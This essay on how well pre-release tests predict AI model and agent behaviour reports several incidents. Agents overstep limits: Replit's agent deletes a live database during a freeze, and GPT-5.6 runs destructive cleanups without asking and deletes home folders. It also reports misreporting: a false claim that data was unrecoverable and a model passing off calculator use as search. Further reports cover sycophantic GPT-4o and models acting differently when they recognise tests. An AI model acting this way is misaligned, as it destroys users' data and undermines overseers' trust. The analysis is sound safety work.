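The compiler bug was hard to reproduce because it depended on how many requests the hardware processed together and whether an engineer had turned on debugging tools. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the bug, and Anthropic removed the workaround in August because engineers believed they had fixed the underlying problem.

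Afterwards, Anthropic added a check for unexpected characters to its release process and developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones. It also decided to run quality evaluations continuously on the live systems.

Companies that build agents on another company's model are exposed to the same faults. If the shop's refund agent had used Sonnet 4 that August, its behavior could have changed without the shop releasing anything, so the shop's gate would not have run. GitHub repeats its tests daily on models already in production, which is a partial remedy because it could reveal a fault affecting 16% of conversations, but probably not one affecting 0.8%.

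### When the users change

OpenAI investigated complaints about its programming agent, Codex, in October 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that neither the staff's own use nor the main product measurements had shown a problem. The team tested every version of the command-line program from 0.40 onward, two months of prompt changes, and the effect of web search, but none of these explained the complaints.

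The investigation found several smaller problems instead. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, and a bug that made the model switch languages mid-answer affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Long conversations also contributed, because Codex replaces a conversation with a summary when it nearly fills the model's memory, and evaluations confirmed that performance falls with each summary in a session.

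A growing share of sessions used these summaries, and users were connecting more tools to the agent. The agent handled these conditions less well, so users could get worse results even if the agent stayed the same. A release suite of short tasks with few tools would keep producing the same success rate while becoming less representative of actual use.

OpenAI removed the older hardware and moved all its employees to the same setup as its customers. It also removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn parts of a program on or off. A new feedback command let engineers trace a complaint to the hardware that produced the answer.

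The investigation apparently missed at least one fault. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, Fitch traces a regression to version 0.43.0, which was released on October 1, 2025, and falls within the range of versions that OpenAI tested. Fitch reported the cause on January 8, 2026, more than three months later. The fault changed the settings that programs received when Codex started them. According to Fitch, it appeared only in the released builds, on computers with certain settings, and produced no obvious error message. The fault's importance is hard to judge because this is Fitch's own account, but it shows why a team should test the finished build on a variety of machines.

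### When users prefer a worse version

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o, a chat model, shows that an A/B test can also support the wrong decision, even though it uses real customers and real conditions. In April 2025 the company released an update that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout.

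OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that before the update launched, offline evaluations were generally good and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off. No release test measured sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive numbers and released the update.

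OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it also used ratings of this kind among its measures in A/B tests. A version that had learned to win approval was therefore likely to do well in the A/B test.

The same could happen with refunds. An agent that refunds everyone who asks would probably score higher on customer satisfaction than a careful agent, so the shop would also have to check whether each refund followed its policy.

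OpenAI now allows problems with honesty, reliability or personality to block a launch, even if the evidence is only testers' judgment and the A/B results look good. This is a reasonable correction, but the company doesn't report how often testers have similar doubts about versions that turn out well. If such doubts are common, a veto would block many good releases. The team could instead hold the release until it has written a specific test for the suspected problem, such as whether the model agrees with a user who is plainly wrong.

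### Agents that deleted data

Reports of a single severe incident usually contain much less about testing. In July 2025, an agent from Replit, a company that makes programming tools, deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin. Fortune (2025) reported that the data covered more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, and that Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes. The agent then told him he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it manually.

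Fortune's report mentions no release test that covered such a deletion, so the case shows that the agent was unsafe in this setting, but not that it had passed a relevant test. Replit's chief executive announced automatic separation of development and live databases, better recovery tools and a planning-only mode for the agent.

More is known about a similar problem a year later, because OpenAI published related test results before it occurred. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes a test of whether a model can complete a task without overwriting the user's own changes. The last row of this table follows from the other two, if the combined score counts the trials that met both conditions:

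| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Avoided overwriting | 88% | 83% |
| Avoided overwriting and completed the task correctly | 44% | 44% |
| Completed the task correctly, among trials without overwriting | 50% | 53% |

A gate that used only the combined score would have rated the two models equal. The newer model overwrote data in 17% of trials, compared with 12% for the older one, but made up for this by doing better in the rest. OpenAI described the avoidance score as slightly lower. *GPT-5.6*, Zvi's commentary on the system card, calls this a "scary place to see performance going backwards". The table doesn't give the number of tasks. With one trial per task and no pairing, the difference would be statistically significant if there were at least about 380 tasks.

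OpenAI got a second warning when it had both models continue records of its employees' programming sessions. GPT-5.6 Sol more often took actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to. In one real internal session, a user had authorized the agent to delete three virtual machines. The agent couldn't find them, so it ran a destructive cleanup on three others without asking. OpenAI noted that such behavior remained rare and advised users to supervise the agent during long tasks.

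Within a week of the system card's publication, OpenAI was investigating reports of deleted files. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI said the deletions mostly happened when users had given the agent full access to their computer, without a sandbox (an isolated area that limits what it can change) or automatic review. He said the agent tried to point `$HOME`, the setting that contains the location of the user's home folder, to a temporary folder, then deleted the real home folder by mistake (quoted in Willison, 2026). AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* records one such report, from the AI investor Matt Shumer, who lost most of the files in his home folder.

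The published test measured whether the model overwrote users' changes, and the system card doesn't describe a test for cleanups run in the wrong folder. The lower avoidance score and the deletions could plausibly have had a common cause, but OpenAI's explanation doesn't establish one. The clearer lesson is that OpenAI measured a decline in a related kind of safety, considered it small and released the model.

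A failure this rare would probably escape a direct test as well. If it occurred in one session out of 100,000, a suite of 1,000 trials would have a 1% chance of containing at least one case, and a staged rollout with 10,000 sessions would have a 10% chance. Over a million sessions, about ten people would lose their files.

Limits on what the agent can do are more promising than a larger test suite. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reported that OpenAI was steering users toward safer permission modes and adding safeguards. By August, according to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), Codex checked the target of a deletion command before running it. A team can test such a limit by issuing the forbidden command itself and confirming that the system refuses, without waiting for a model to make the mistake.

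### How well do tests predict behavior in use?

Incidents prove that a gate can miss failures, but not how often it does. Suppose two companies each make 200 releases, and the public learns of five bad ones from each. The first company's gate also blocked 45 bad versions, so it caught 90% of the known bad versions, while the second company's gate blocked none. Their public records would look the same because companies rarely report the releases they block. Those records also omit failures that nobody notices.

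Estimating how well tests work requires predictions made before each release and measurements made after it, including for releases where nothing went wrong. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues provide both for unwanted behavior, such as lying about using a tool, in OpenAI's chat models. They took recent conversations with the old model, removed its last response and had the new model write another. An LLM judge flagged unwanted responses, and the share it flagged was the forecast. After the release, they applied the same judge to real conversations with the new model.

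OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of behavior before looking at the real rates, although the forecasts included an improvement to the method made after the model's release. Across the four releases, the median error was a factor of 1.5. For a forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 responses, an error of that size means a real rate of about 7 or 15.

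The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in the predicted rate of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real systems, not from changes in what users asked.

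The comparison with OpenAI's usual tests is more relevant to release gates. Those tests use difficult conversations that had produced bad responses in the past. In the 13 cases where the real rate had changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between models, the usual tests predicted the direction of the change seven times, about as often as a coin toss would. The simulation was right 12 times. With so few cases, the true accuracy of the usual tests could be anywhere from 29% to 77%. Even so, a test that is good at provoking failures may be a poor guide to whether they will become more common.

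Across all 20 behaviors, the simulation was no better on average than assuming the old model's rates would continue. Many rates hardly changed, so that assumption was hard to beat. The simulation did better where rates changed substantially, which is where a forecast is most useful for deciding whether to release.

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Agents are also harder to simulate than chat models because their tools change files and databases, so OpenAI had another language model imitate the tools' replies, using copies of the original code and records of past tool calls. In a test with 120,000 of its employees' sessions, a judge could barely distinguish the simulated sessions from real ones.

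Tests should be realistic partly because some models recognize when they are being tested and may then behave differently. According to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), Anthropic found signs that this recognition had influenced a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The audits examined behavior rather than task completion, and cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the recognition changed the results.

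None of these accounts compares an agent's success rate before release with the share of tasks it completed for users afterwards. Keeta's satisfaction figures come closer, but a customer can be satisfied even if the agent didn't solve their problem. A shop could make the comparison by checking a random sample of live conversations. With 1,000 conversations and a success rate near 80%, the estimate would be accurate to within about 2.5 percentage points. Checking them would take more work than grading a test, because live conversations have no reference answers and a person would have to decide the right outcome for each one.
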